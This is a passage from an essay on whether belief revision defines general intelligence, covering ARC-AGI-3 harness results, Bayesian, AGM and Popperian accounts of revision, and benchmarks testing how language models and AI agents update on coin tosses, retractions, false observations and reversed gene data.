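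Harnesses built for the games can raise scores sharply on some of them. In one public game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another it scored 0% with or without it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way with no change to the model. The team reran games with scores below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the total. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and developers can study them in advance. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

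### Whether the test measures efficient learning

The number of actions is a reasonable stand-in for experience, E, but priors, P, are harder to account for. The games need only Core Knowledge, while a model starts with far more, and nobody measures how much of it helps. A player who has spent years on puzzle games will need fewer moves than one who hasn't, and the score doesn't distinguish that player from a fast learner. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes direct preparation harder, but a company could still train its model on thousands of other games that nobody outside the company has seen.

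Some of the intelligence behind a high score in the 2026 ARC Prize belongs to the people who designed the system. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports winning scores of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, from systems that ran offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices for the result, rather than any single idea.

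There is also almost no working link between Chollet's formula and the items. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, observes that the formalism "plays no operative role in the test". People design the items by hand and set their difficulty by how well other people do. Nobody has calculated the generalisation difficulty of a single game, so a tester can't say that one is twice as hard as another except in human terms. (Other tests define difficulty mathematically.)

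One design rule does resemble the theory, because it compares program lengths as Chollet's formula does. The designers treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule checks a game's novelty, not its difficulty, and it is lenient. If each separate solution ran to 1,000 lines, the games would count as too similar only if a joint program could solve both in 1,000 lines or fewer, so two games could share a good deal and still pass.

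Some early failures may have come more from trouble perceiving the grid than from trouble learning. People saw a coloured picture, while models received the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3 scores. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 did very well in one game with the Duke harness and the same grid format. But that harness let the model run code to transform the grid, which may have helped it perceive it. High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, since a model that finishes a game efficiently must have perceived it well enough.

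The test covers a narrow range of tasks. All its games are turn-based, take place on a small grid, follow fixed rules and have a definite end. None involves conversation, controlling a body or work that lasts for weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize has also said since launching ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test is not "proof of achieving AGI".

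This position is consistent with ARC Prize's earlier use of low scores as evidence that AGI had not arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, failing at simple games that people can learn is evidence against AGI, but succeeding at them leaves most human skills untested. ARC Prize accepts that GPT-6 Astra met the standard it had set, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. A human baseline for innovation will be harder to establish, because nobody can count the actions a typical person needs to invent something new.

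## Why revising beliefs against observation might define intelligence

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay fixed, but outside games, evidence can mislead and facts can change. Some researchers therefore argue that the mark of general intelligence is revising one's beliefs well when observations contradict them. Whether that could work as a definition depends on what "well" means, and philosophers and logicians have developed three detailed accounts of it.

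### Changing how confident one is

Bayes' rule treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

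The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the rule with the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun bending starlight, as Einstein had predicted. Suppose a physicist beforehand gave Einstein's theory a 10% chance of being true, and the bending a 5% chance of being seen if the theory was false. P(E) is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145, and the physicist's credence should rise to 0.1/0.145, or 69%. If the bending had been 80% likely even if the theory was false, the credence should rise only to 12%.

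Credences must also be consistent with each other. Someone who is 75% sure that a claim is true and 30% sure that it is false should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $105 and always pay $100, so the buyer is certain to lose $5.

Under a strict reading, the rule forbids one kind of revision that seems reasonable. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity after working out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He had no new observations, so according to the rule his confidence should not have changed.

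### Two observers with the same answer

Suppose an observer knows only that a coin lands heads with some fixed probability, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The prior counts as two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail. Two observers with different histories watch the same sixteen new tosses, twelve of them heads.

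| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tosses | 1 head in 2 | 20 heads in 40 |
| Prediction before the new tosses | 2/4 = 0.50 | 21/42 = 0.50 |
| Prediction after the new tosses | 14/20 = 0.70 | 33/58 ≈ 0.57 |

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses coins like this to test language models, and it separates the content of a belief from its weight. The content is the current prediction, and the weight is the number of new observations it is worth, here 2 and 40. An observer instructed to treat the coin as fair whatever happens would also say 0.5, even after a million heads. Because all three observers give the same current answer, a tester can distinguish them only by supplying new evidence and asking again.

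More weight isn't always better. If someone swaps the coin after the fortieth toss for one that lands heads three times in four, the second observer will need about 168 tosses of the new coin to reach an estimate of 0.70. The formula assumes the coin never changes, so in a changing world a good reviser must also notice when old evidence is out of date.

### Changing which statements one accepts

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change, now called AGM after their initials. It has no degrees of belief. A system either accepts a statement or doesn't, and it can change its set of beliefs in three ways:

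- Expansion adds a statement and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a statement, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision adds a statement and removes whatever would contradict it.

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, give an example. A system believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. It concludes that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Revision takes two steps:

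K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is the set of beliefs, p is the news and ¬p is its denial. The system first contracts K (÷) by giving up the belief that Massaguassú is *not* in Brazil. That belief follows from the original three, so the system must also give up at least one of them. It then expands K (+) by adding the news.

Logic alone doesn't determine which of the three beliefs to drop. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful each one is for inquiry and decisions, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature should usually be kept over a single reported fact. Here all three beliefs are single facts, so the ranking would have to be based on something else, such as the reliability of each source. There is little guidance in AGM on how to obtain that ranking.

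The result of a revision must include the new information, contain no contradiction and keep as much as possible of what the system believed before. Critics object to the first condition because a sensible system may refuse to believe an absurd report. They also object to Recovery, a condition on contraction (the removal of a belief), under which restoring a removed belief also restores every belief that was lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then confirms that she had a child, Recovery restores the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only source for that belief was the novel.

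### Looking for one's own mistakes

Bayes' rule and AGM describe what to do once evidence arrives. The philosopher Karl Popper was more interested in how people look for evidence that could prove them wrong. In his published lecture *Science* (1957), Popper contrasts Alfred Adler's psychology with Einstein's prediction that stars near the Sun would seem to shift. An Adlerian could use feelings of inferiority to explain both why one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and why another died trying to save the child. Since the theory fitted whatever people did, nothing they did could support it. Einstein's theory, by contrast, would have been false if the stars had not seemed to shift.

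Popper's version of good revision therefore starts before the observation. Whoever proposes a theory should say what would refute it, try seriously to find that, and not add an excuse afterwards if it turns up. Popper (1966), in *A Realist View of Logic, Physics, and History*, writes the process as a cycle:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

In Popper's cycle, a problem (P₁) leads to a tentative theory (TT), then to attempts to eliminate its errors (EE), and then to a new problem (P₂). Popper also applied the cycle to living things. For example, after a species solves the problem of reproducing, parents and offspring may crowd one another out, a new problem that scattering the offspring would solve. Unlike the other two accounts, the cycle includes a step for inventing new theories, but it doesn't explain how to think of a good one.

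### The case for revision as the defining property

The simplest argument is that no fixed body of knowledge can cover a changing world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski et al., 2024) describes a small agent in a much bigger world. The agent can't store everything, so to do well it must keep taking in some information and discarding the rest.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* by making the agent part of its environment, which then always has more capacity than the agent. In their setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the formal argument is less convincing than the informal one, because their measure of success rewards an agent for how much continual learning improves its predictions. An agent that stops learning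 therefore does badly by construction, much as AIXI comes top of the Legg-Hutter ranking by construction.

A second argument is that even a well-trained system will make mistakes in conditions its training didn't cover, and revising its beliefs lets it avoid repeating them. A delivery robot that can't update its map will drive to the same closed bridge every morning, whereas one that can will do so only once. Engineers could correct the map instead, but then the robot is reliable only while someone is monitoring it. Turing made the related point that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" in a 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*.

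Some definitions of intelligence explicitly include error correction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the view that intelligence may consist of making predictions and correcting them after errors. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge through conjecture, criticism and error correction. Such knowledge explains observations by mechanisms that people can't observe, and it can be used to answer what-if questions. Thomas calls the ability to solve problems with this knowledge competence, and treats it as separate from intelligence. A pocket calculator contains knowledge but never learns, so it has no intelligence by this definition. Thomas thinks many modern AI systems have high competence but low intelligence.

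Thomas's main argument is that a system can't discover some of its errors by collecting more observations. For example, a barometer falls before a storm. Someone who only records readings and weather can become very sure that the two go together, but the records would look the same whether low readings caused storms or falling air pressure caused both. Pushing the needle down by hand would show which is true. A system whose hypotheses cover only which things occur together can't represent that experiment, so more records will never reveal its mistake. Thomas writes that Bayes' rule "reweights" the hypotheses it is given, and someone still has to supply the one about air pressure.

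One of Thomas's proposed measures is the explanatory creation rate. Each new explanation earns points for the tests it survives, and harder tests are worth more. The tester then divides the total by the resources used. An explanation that survives tests worth 0.9 and 0.6 and takes 3 units of resources scores 0.5. Explanations that don't change what the system expects from an intervention, such as pushing the needle, earn nothing. The tester still has to choose the weights and decide which explanations count as new.

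Thomas also argues that training can't give a language model new hypotheses, because it only adjusts numbers within a fixed design. This seems to confuse the models that training can produce, which the design does limit, with the theories that one trained model can consider. A trained model can write down many theories, in words or as programs, then test and replace them, as models did with the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games. Thomas credits apparent discoveries in conversation to the person, who chooses the questions and keeps the good answers. That explanation doesn't cover systems that work alone. However, when the science agents in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) were left to plan for themselves, they ran tests without ever stating a belief and updating it.

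Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, argues that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence while their knowledge consists of statistical associations between pieces of text. They would need to assign credences to propositions that stay the same across wordings and languages, and those credences would have to obey the laws of probability. A system that is 90% sure an object is a cup but only 60% sure it is a container breaks those laws, since every cup is a container.

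In Soru's example, a security camera records someone with a box at the gate at 22:04. Judging whether this is a courier or a burglar depends on several beliefs, including the local burglary rate, the carrier's delivery hours and whether the household is expecting a parcel. If the household cancels its order, a system with separate propositions can change that one belief and recalculate, whereas a system that stores only associations has no single place to make the change.

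According to Soru, a pure language model would refute the argument if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and it applied them to every case they logically cover. Naming a possible refutation is the kind of commitment Popper asked for. But Soru allows that the required structure may already exist inside a model's weights, and says this would only strengthen the case for building it explicitly. A model that passed the test would presumably pass because its weights held such a structure. Explicit propositions would then be useful for checking the system's beliefs, but not necessary for superhuman intelligence.

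### The case against

Revision may matter only as a means to good performance. Even Kumar and colleagues say that an agent must take in and discard information to perform well. Two systems could give equally good medical advice for ten years, one by correcting itself as new trials come in and the other because its makers had somehow foreseen the results. Patients would have no reason to prefer the first, and the Legg-Hutter score would rate the two equally. Real makers can't foresee everything, so real systems need revision, but that doesn't show that intelligence consists of it.

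A system may also act well without any beliefs that a tester could identify. Popper's species corrected its errors without believing anything. *General agents contain world models* (2025) partly addresses this problem by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment, even if nobody built one in. A tester can recover the model by giving the agent many goals and recording what it does. If a robot takes the bridge for some errands and the tunnel for others, the tester can infer how reliable it expects each route to be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, though randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

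These proofs weaken the case for explicit propositions, since a general agent's knowledge can be spread throughout its behaviour. But they don't show that the agent revises anything, because an agent with an accurate, fixed model would satisfy the theorem until the environment changed.

People revise their beliefs badly and still count as intelligent. No human meets the standard set by Bayes' rule, which requires perfectly precise credences and certainty about every logical truth. AGM treats a system as accepting everything its beliefs imply, which makes the belief set infinite, and Almeida and Casals note that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. Popper's standard is also hard to meet. He complained that Marx's followers reinterpreted their theory when its predictions failed.

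People make some systematic errors when they revise their beliefs. Li and colleagues cite research by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found that people's confidence depends more on how extreme the evidence is than on how much of it there is. Three heads in three tosses may look like stronger evidence that a coin favours heads than sixty in a hundred. With a uniform prior, though, the probability that it does is 94% after the three tosses and about 98% after the hundred. Because people make such errors, general intelligence can't require perfect revision, though a lower standard based on how well people do is still possible.

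The hardest objection to answer is that an observer who updates well still learns little if its hypotheses are poor. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses, the observer with a uniform prior has seen 500 heads and still puts the probability of heads at 0.5, now with great confidence, while a child would have noticed the pattern. The observer has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but none of its hypotheses lets one toss depend on the last. AIXI would find the pattern because it starts with every computable hypothesis, but AIXI itself is uncomputable.

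Bayes' rule also does not specify the prior. After someone observes a hundred black ravens, the probability that the next raven is black can rise or fall, depending on which coherent prior they started with.

### The claim that survives

Revision is not enough for general intelligence, as the observer of the alternating coin shows. A spam filter that updated flawlessly on every message would be another example, because it could still only sort email.

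Whether intelligence requires revision depends on how broadly "revision" is defined. If it means any change in response to feedback, it meets Bakshi's necessity rule far more easily than embodiment did, because a system that never changed in this way could not acquire a skill at all. But this definition also includes ordinary training, which almost every AI system has undergone.

The claim becomes more interesting when it concerns revision after training, which a system needs if it must cope with changes nobody prepared it for, without engineers to correct it. Most people would expect anything they called generally intelligent to cope this way. Such revision requires the system to change its predictions and decisions by roughly the right amount when observations contradict what it relied on before. The system doesn't have to store its beliefs as explicit propositions or keep its credences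 perfectly coherent, since people do neither.

Revising beliefs against observation is one component of general intelligence, alongside the ability to come up with hypotheses worth testing. A tester should report the two separately, because a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

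## Testing whether AI systems revise their beliefs

A test of belief revision needs a standard for how an answer should change when the evidence changes. An exact rule exists for coin tosses but often not for chemistry experiments, so the tests closest to real work are the hardest to interpret.

### How many observations a belief is worth

Li and colleagues measured a belief's weight in nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The models have 8 to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model saw either a list of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary of the same tosses. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and asked for a prediction. The list and the summary contain the same evidence, so an ideal observer would make the same prediction from either.

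To find the weight, they compared the effect of the old tosses with the effect of the new ones. Consider an observer who applies Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. If the 64 old tosses had been 75% heads instead of 25%, the final prediction would be 0.39 higher. If the 16 new tosses had been 75% heads instead of 25%, it would be only 0.098 higher. The old evidence has four times the effect of the new, so it is worth 4 × 16, or 64, tosses. The general formula is

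w = m × a / S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final prediction depends on the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new proportion. Because the weight is a ratio, a model that pulls all its predictions towards 0.5 isn't penalised for that habit.

Li and colleagues asked for the prediction in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the chance of heads on the next toss. The table shows the weights for four of the models.

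| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarised. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Some of these figures are averages of quite different kinds of answer. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion in 74% of its answers, as if the new tosses had never happened, and took the new tosses into account in most of the others.

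Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the amount of evidence afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a count, so the layout of the text can affect the estimate. To test this, they edited the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models so that each predicted what it would have predicted after a different list of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the edit's effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for real lists. The edit's effect persisted when the new tosses were replaced with a passage of the same length about a library. The edit had given these models a prediction with little evidence to support it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the effect of a similar edit lasted about as well as that of a real list, so the explanation may not apply to every model design.

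Writing out the counts fixed the problem. When three of the models were allowed to reason in writing before answering, they nearly always wrote down the numbers of old heads and tails, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads in a list that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%.

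Newer commercial models did well on this task. Gemini 4 Argon gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66. GPT-6 Sol gave them 67 to 72 when they were listed, but only 39 to 49 when they were summarized. The comparison is slightly uneven because Claude always reasons before it answers, while GPT-6 Sol had its reasoning switched off.

The experiment has an exact standard because the evidence is reliable and the models are told what kind of process produces it. Li and colleagues also gave the models a report of the coin's bias from a source with a stated record of accuracy. After seeing 16 tosses, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Both responses are defensible because no single weight is correct for such a report; the weight depends on what the source does when it is wrong.

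### When a conclusion loses its support

Losing a reason for a belief doesn't always mean giving up the belief. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* by asking models to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B, and the tester then withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because B also has the highest score. In other cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

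Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change and 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing benchmarks, on which the models' initial answers were less accurate.

| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Correct after, answer should stay | Correct after, answer should change |
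|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Keeping track of events (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

If a tester had used only cases where the answer should change, the models would have looked excellent at choosing candidates. A system that drops its answer whenever someone questions the support for it can do well on such a test without weighing any evidence.

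Having the model write a short explanation before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In some of the explanations that still led to wrong answers, the model left out a candidate that had lost priority and compared only the other two. In terms of AGM, the theory of belief change, it treated the removal of a statement as evidence against the candidate.

Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their score on these cases by 8.6 percentage points for candidates but lowered it slightly on FOLIO. Training on withdrawal cases helped much more, but mainly on the kind of task used in training. The models seemed to learn that task better than the general principle.

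All ten models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. The wording of the questions may also have misled the models. Someone told to withdraw the statement "B has priority" might take it as a hint that B is no longer an option. Giving people the same questions would show how much of the failure comes from the wording.

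### Exploring unfamiliar worlds

In the coin and candidate tests, the tester supplies all the evidence. AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, makes the system find its own. It has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. The player first explores a world with no goal or score, and can reset it to the start at any time. When the player feels ready, a test begins. It takes one of three forms:

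- The player sees a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- One of the world's rules changes partway through, and the player must say when. A late answer earns part of the credit, and one that is too early earns none.
- The player must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than the models in every world and on every kind of test. While exploring, people used about 12.5% of their actions to reset the world and another 12.5% to wait and see what happened. The two together made up less than 7% of each model's actions, and Claude never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time.

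The models also had trouble revising what they had learned. Their written reasoning shows that they sometimes noticed that the test contradicted a rule but still used that rule to predict what was hidden. Separate tests of noticing and explaining could miss this failure. The scores can't confirm it, because a low score could also mean that the model never learned the original rules.

The human baseline is generous too. Twenty people tried each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results. On a problem scored right or wrong, the human score is therefore perfect if five of the twenty succeed. If all twenty guessed at random among six options, at least five would succeed about 23% of the time. Warrier and colleagues chose this baseline because some online participants make little effort. That is a fair concern, but the baseline reflects fairly successful people rather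 than typical ones. Each model had one attempt per problem. The models are also old, and systems released since have closed a similar gap on ARC-AGI-3.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) isolates revision better by giving each model the same games with and without a false observation. Its benchmark has 474 games in which the model asks questions to find something hidden. In the revision test, the game gives a false answer to the second question and corrects it on the next turn.

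Suppose the hidden number is 7, from a range of 1 to 8. The model's first question is whether the number is odd, and the game answers yes. Its second question is whether the number is above 4, and the game wrongly answers no, which leaves 1 and 3. Correcting that answer rules out 1 and 3 and brings back 5 and 7. The model should then revise the reasoning it based on the wrong answer and still treat the number as odd.

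| Model | Games solved normally | Solved with a corrected observation | Solved with irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 57.6% | 70.3% |

The correction reduced every model's successes more than irrelevant text did, so distraction alone probably doesn't explain the losses. Part of the drop may come from the game's rules. Submitting an answer ends the game, so a model that answers straight after the false reply loses before it sees the correction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost the largest shares of their successes, also normally needed the fewest turns. Some failures also come from breaking the required answer format, which has little to do with belief.

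Another test in the same benchmark suggests why revision might be hard. Fan and colleagues gave each model all the evidence in a game, had it solve the game, and asked which observations it didn't need. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded 83% of them, and its success rate then fell from 70.8% to 48.9%. A model that can't identify which observations its answer depends on will have trouble determining what to change when one of them turns out to be false.

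### How agents handle evidence in scientific work

Scientific work also involves tools, long sequences of steps and hypotheses that nobody has listed in advance. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. Some tasks were routine, such as running a standard simulation. Others required the agent to work out the answer from evidence, such as identifying unknown ions in a small sample by adding reagents, heating the mixture and watching for colour changes.

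The team took a sample of the runs and labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to a conclusion. They then recorded which steps depended on which others, and looked for patterns:

- In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested.
- In 71%, it never updated a belief.
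- In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.
- In 7%, it used several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

The 26% is a share of runs, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Ignoring a result can also be harmless in a routine task. The rate was 82% in the routine areas and 60% in those that depended on forming and testing hypotheses. The 60% is more relevant here, and it is still high for work in which the purpose of a test is to learn from the result.

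Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also did the labelling. Human experts checked a sample of 25 runs and agreed with its labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This supports the labels, although 25 runs is a small sample for eight areas. The age of the models is a larger limitation. The other two were a 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. Applying the same labels to human scientists' notes would help, since people also leave plenty of results unused.

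Ríos-García and colleagues tried to help the agents by starting them partway through an earlier successful run. On some routine tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. But when the task was to identify ions or work out a molecule's structure, the agents improved only if they received almost the entire solution.

### Whether an answer depends on the data

An agent can run a sensible analysis and still take its answer from memory. An answer has evidence grounding if it changes when the evidence for it is removed or reversed, and otherwise stays the same. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested for evidence grounding with questions about which genes are active in which cells.

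In one question, the agent gets a data file from human hamstring tendon and must say which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a calculation that settles the question. Here, it is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 comes out highest, which matches the benchmark's answer.
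2. Make a version of the file that changes nothing important, with the cells and genes in a different order and new labels for the cells and donors. The answer should stay PECAM1.
3. Make a version without PECAM1. The agent should change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question.
4. Make a version that swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7. The calculation now favours PAX7, and so should the agent.
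5. Run the agent separately on each version and compare the answers.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) gives credit for the original answer only if the agent also responds properly to the removal and the reversal:

EGA = P[a(E) = c, and (a(E₁) ≠ a(E) or flag(E₁)), and a(E₂) = c′]

E is the original file, E₁ is the file with the evidence removed, and E₂ is the file with the evidence reversed. a is the agent's answer on a file, and "flag" means the agent says the question can't be answered from the data. The correct answer is c for the original file and c′ for the reversed one. Zhang and Li use the reordered file to check separately that answers don't change for no reason.

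All sixteen runs on this question gave the correct answer with the original file, but only three earned credit.

| Runs | Original file | PECAM1 removed | Values swapped | EGA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by Claude Haiku 4.5 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but says the data can't decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 by GPT-5.6-Terra | PECAM1 | PECAM1, "partial support" | PAX7 | No |
| 11 by other agents or on other attempts | PECAM1 | PECAM1, "partial support" | PECAM1 | No |

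Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the file but still chose it as "the only option left", and it received full marks on the benchmark.

Zhang and Li prove that a single run cannot establish that an agent's answer is grounded in the file it analyses. One agent might analyse the original file and answer PECAM1, but switch to PAX7 if someone swapped the values. A second agent might take the same steps on the original file, but answer PECAM1 whatever the file contained. Only the first agent is grounded, yet anyone who sees only the runs on the original file must give both the same score. Such a pair is possible for any run, however careful the analysis looks.

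The same argument limits the paper's own method. Two agents could agree on the original, removed and reversed files but differ on a fourth version. Testing more versions strengthens the evidence for grounding but can't prove it. The proof covers only scorers who see the agent's steps and answer, so it doesn't address what someone might learn by examining the model's internal workings.

On 18 questions, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without any data. Their EGA was 41%.

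| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence disappeared but didn't say that anything was missing, and it may have been guessing in those cases. Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter version of EGA that requires the agent to say that evidence is missing, on which every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

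A low EGA doesn't always mean bad reasoning. If PECAM1 is missing and the data rule out the other three options, choosing PECAM1 is sensible in a multiple-choice test. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the benchmark gave less than half as much credit for the old answer after a removal.

The reversed files are harder to judge. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, so a biologist who saw PAX7 in its place might suspect a labelling error, and Bayes' rule would support some resistance to one strange file. An agent gets no credit under EGA for that suspicion, even if it explains it. But in most of the runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed the reversal only slightly more often (67%) when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary.

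To test whether memory was interfering, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data barely changed, so they could do the analysis. With the coded names, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

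This helps explain why Claude Opus 5.5 weighed coin tosses almost perfectly but followed reversed gene data only 59% of the time. It had no earlier beliefs about the coin. A test with unfamiliar material can therefore overstate how well a system revises beliefs it already holds, which are usually the ones that matter in science.

Zhang and Li had Claude Opus 5.5 grade the runs with access to the benchmark's answer. Claude usually gave a run that followed the reversed data a lower score than one that ignored them. When Zhang and Li told it to grade whether a run's answer followed from the data, it preferred the run that followed the data about 83% of the time.

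Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be settled by a single calculation, and the data contradicted or failed to support the official answer in four of those. Each of the remaining 18 questions is worth more than five percentage points, so the order of the models could easily change. But the gap between 95% and 41% is much too large to depend on one or two questions.

### Whether writing hypotheses down helps

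Writing out the counts helped with coins, so writing out hypotheses might help in science. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes a harness that makes an agent record each hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. It can call a hypothesis supported if the probability is 0.8 or higher, and refuted if it is 0.2 or lower.

An agent using GPT-5.5 that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the harness, GPT-5.5 updated its beliefs after seeing evidence 78% of the time. Some of the updates were large. For example, it lowered the probability it gave to one explanation of how atoms arrange themselves in a crystal from 0.50 to 0.14.

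This is weak evidence of better revision, because the harness more or less requires the agent to record updates. The comparison used three runs of each kind and examined the steps the agents took, not the accuracy of their conclusions. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was ever overturned. The agent may have favoured the right hypotheses, or it may not have tested them rigorously enough.

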